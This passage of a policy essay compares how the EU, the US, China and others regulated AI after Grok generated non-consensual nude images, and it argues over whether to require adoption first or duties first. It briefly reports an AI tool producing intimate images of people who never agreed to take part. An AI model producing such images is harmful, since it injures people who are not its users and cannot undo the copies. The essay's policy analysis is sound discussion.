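Europe had rules that applied, but opened its formal case later than any other government in the table and has not decided it. It was much faster to write a new rule banning such image tools, which EU lawmakers agreed on by May and which took effect on 2 December. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten largest sites of this kind were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a ban. A better test would be to compare the number of visits from the EU in a year's time with October's figure of more than six million. In the same months, the EU postponed its high-risk rules and planned to invest billions, so regulation is only part of its policy.

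Before the images appeared, the United States had already passed the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps victims who have found an image, but does little about a system that posts hundreds of thousands a day. Federal agencies must also already monitor their own AI, while the EU's equivalent requirement for high-risk systems still has little effect.

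China blocks X, so the case provides little evidence of how well its system works. A Chinese provider would have needed an assessment before offering such a tool to the public, but outsiders cannot tell how often Chinese filters fail in use. The label "controls" also leaves out China's AI Plus initiative, whose targets for AI adoption are more specific than those of the EU or the United States.

The summary also omits the first countries to act, Indonesia and Malaysia, which used ordinary communications law within two weeks. A government's speed depended less on whether it had an AI law than on whether an official could act before completing an investigation.

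### Adoption first or duties first

The best argument for putting adoption first is that lawmakers are bad at predicting failures. The AI Act of 2024 had detailed rules for recruitment software and medical devices, but its list of banned practices did not include tools that undress people, which the EU had to add after the harm had happened. Its lawmakers also admitted in the 2026 amendment that late standards and unprepared authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Fixed costs weigh most on small companies. A monitoring plan costing €100,000 a year would take 5% of turnover at a company with a turnover of €2 million, but almost none of a large company's. A government that waits can write rules for failures that occur in real use.

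Waiting works best when the people harmed are customers, because they can complain or leave. The people in Grok's images were often not its users, and the feature was popular, so a company that watched only usage figures would have considered it a success. This is the best argument for imposing duties first, especially for harms that can't be undone, such as an image that others have already copied. A risk assessment before release would have been a small burden for xAI compared with the investigations that followed. Vergnolle accepts the need for duties but doubts that Europe needs more of them, since it has yet to enforce those it has.

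The two sides disagree less about ordinary business software, where a wrong answer wastes some of a customer's time and the company can correct it. Light duties and fast adoption are easier to defend for such software than for systems that strangers can use against people who never agreed to take part.

There is little evidence on outcomes, but AI adoption varies very widely between countries with the same law. Eurostat found that 42% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in Denmark in 2025, compared with 5% in Romania, although both countries are under the AI Act. Skills, company size and money probably explain much of that gap. Microsoft estimated that 61% of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 44% in France and 28% in the United States. The estimate relies on Microsoft's own usage data, which may represent some countries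 better than others. These figures are evidence against the idea that regulation determines how fast AI spreads. They don't show that monitoring duties have no effect on adoption, because the EU's high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply.

No government in the comparison appears to have published how often a particular harmful failure occurred before and after a monitoring duty took effect. Counts of incidents in the press can't fill this gap because they are poor measures of frequency. The EU's postponed dates offer a chance to collect better evidence, since the rules will cover recruitment software in December 2027 and AI in medical devices eight months later. Authorities could see whether error rates fell first in recruitment software, but only if they began measuring random samples of both before December 2027.
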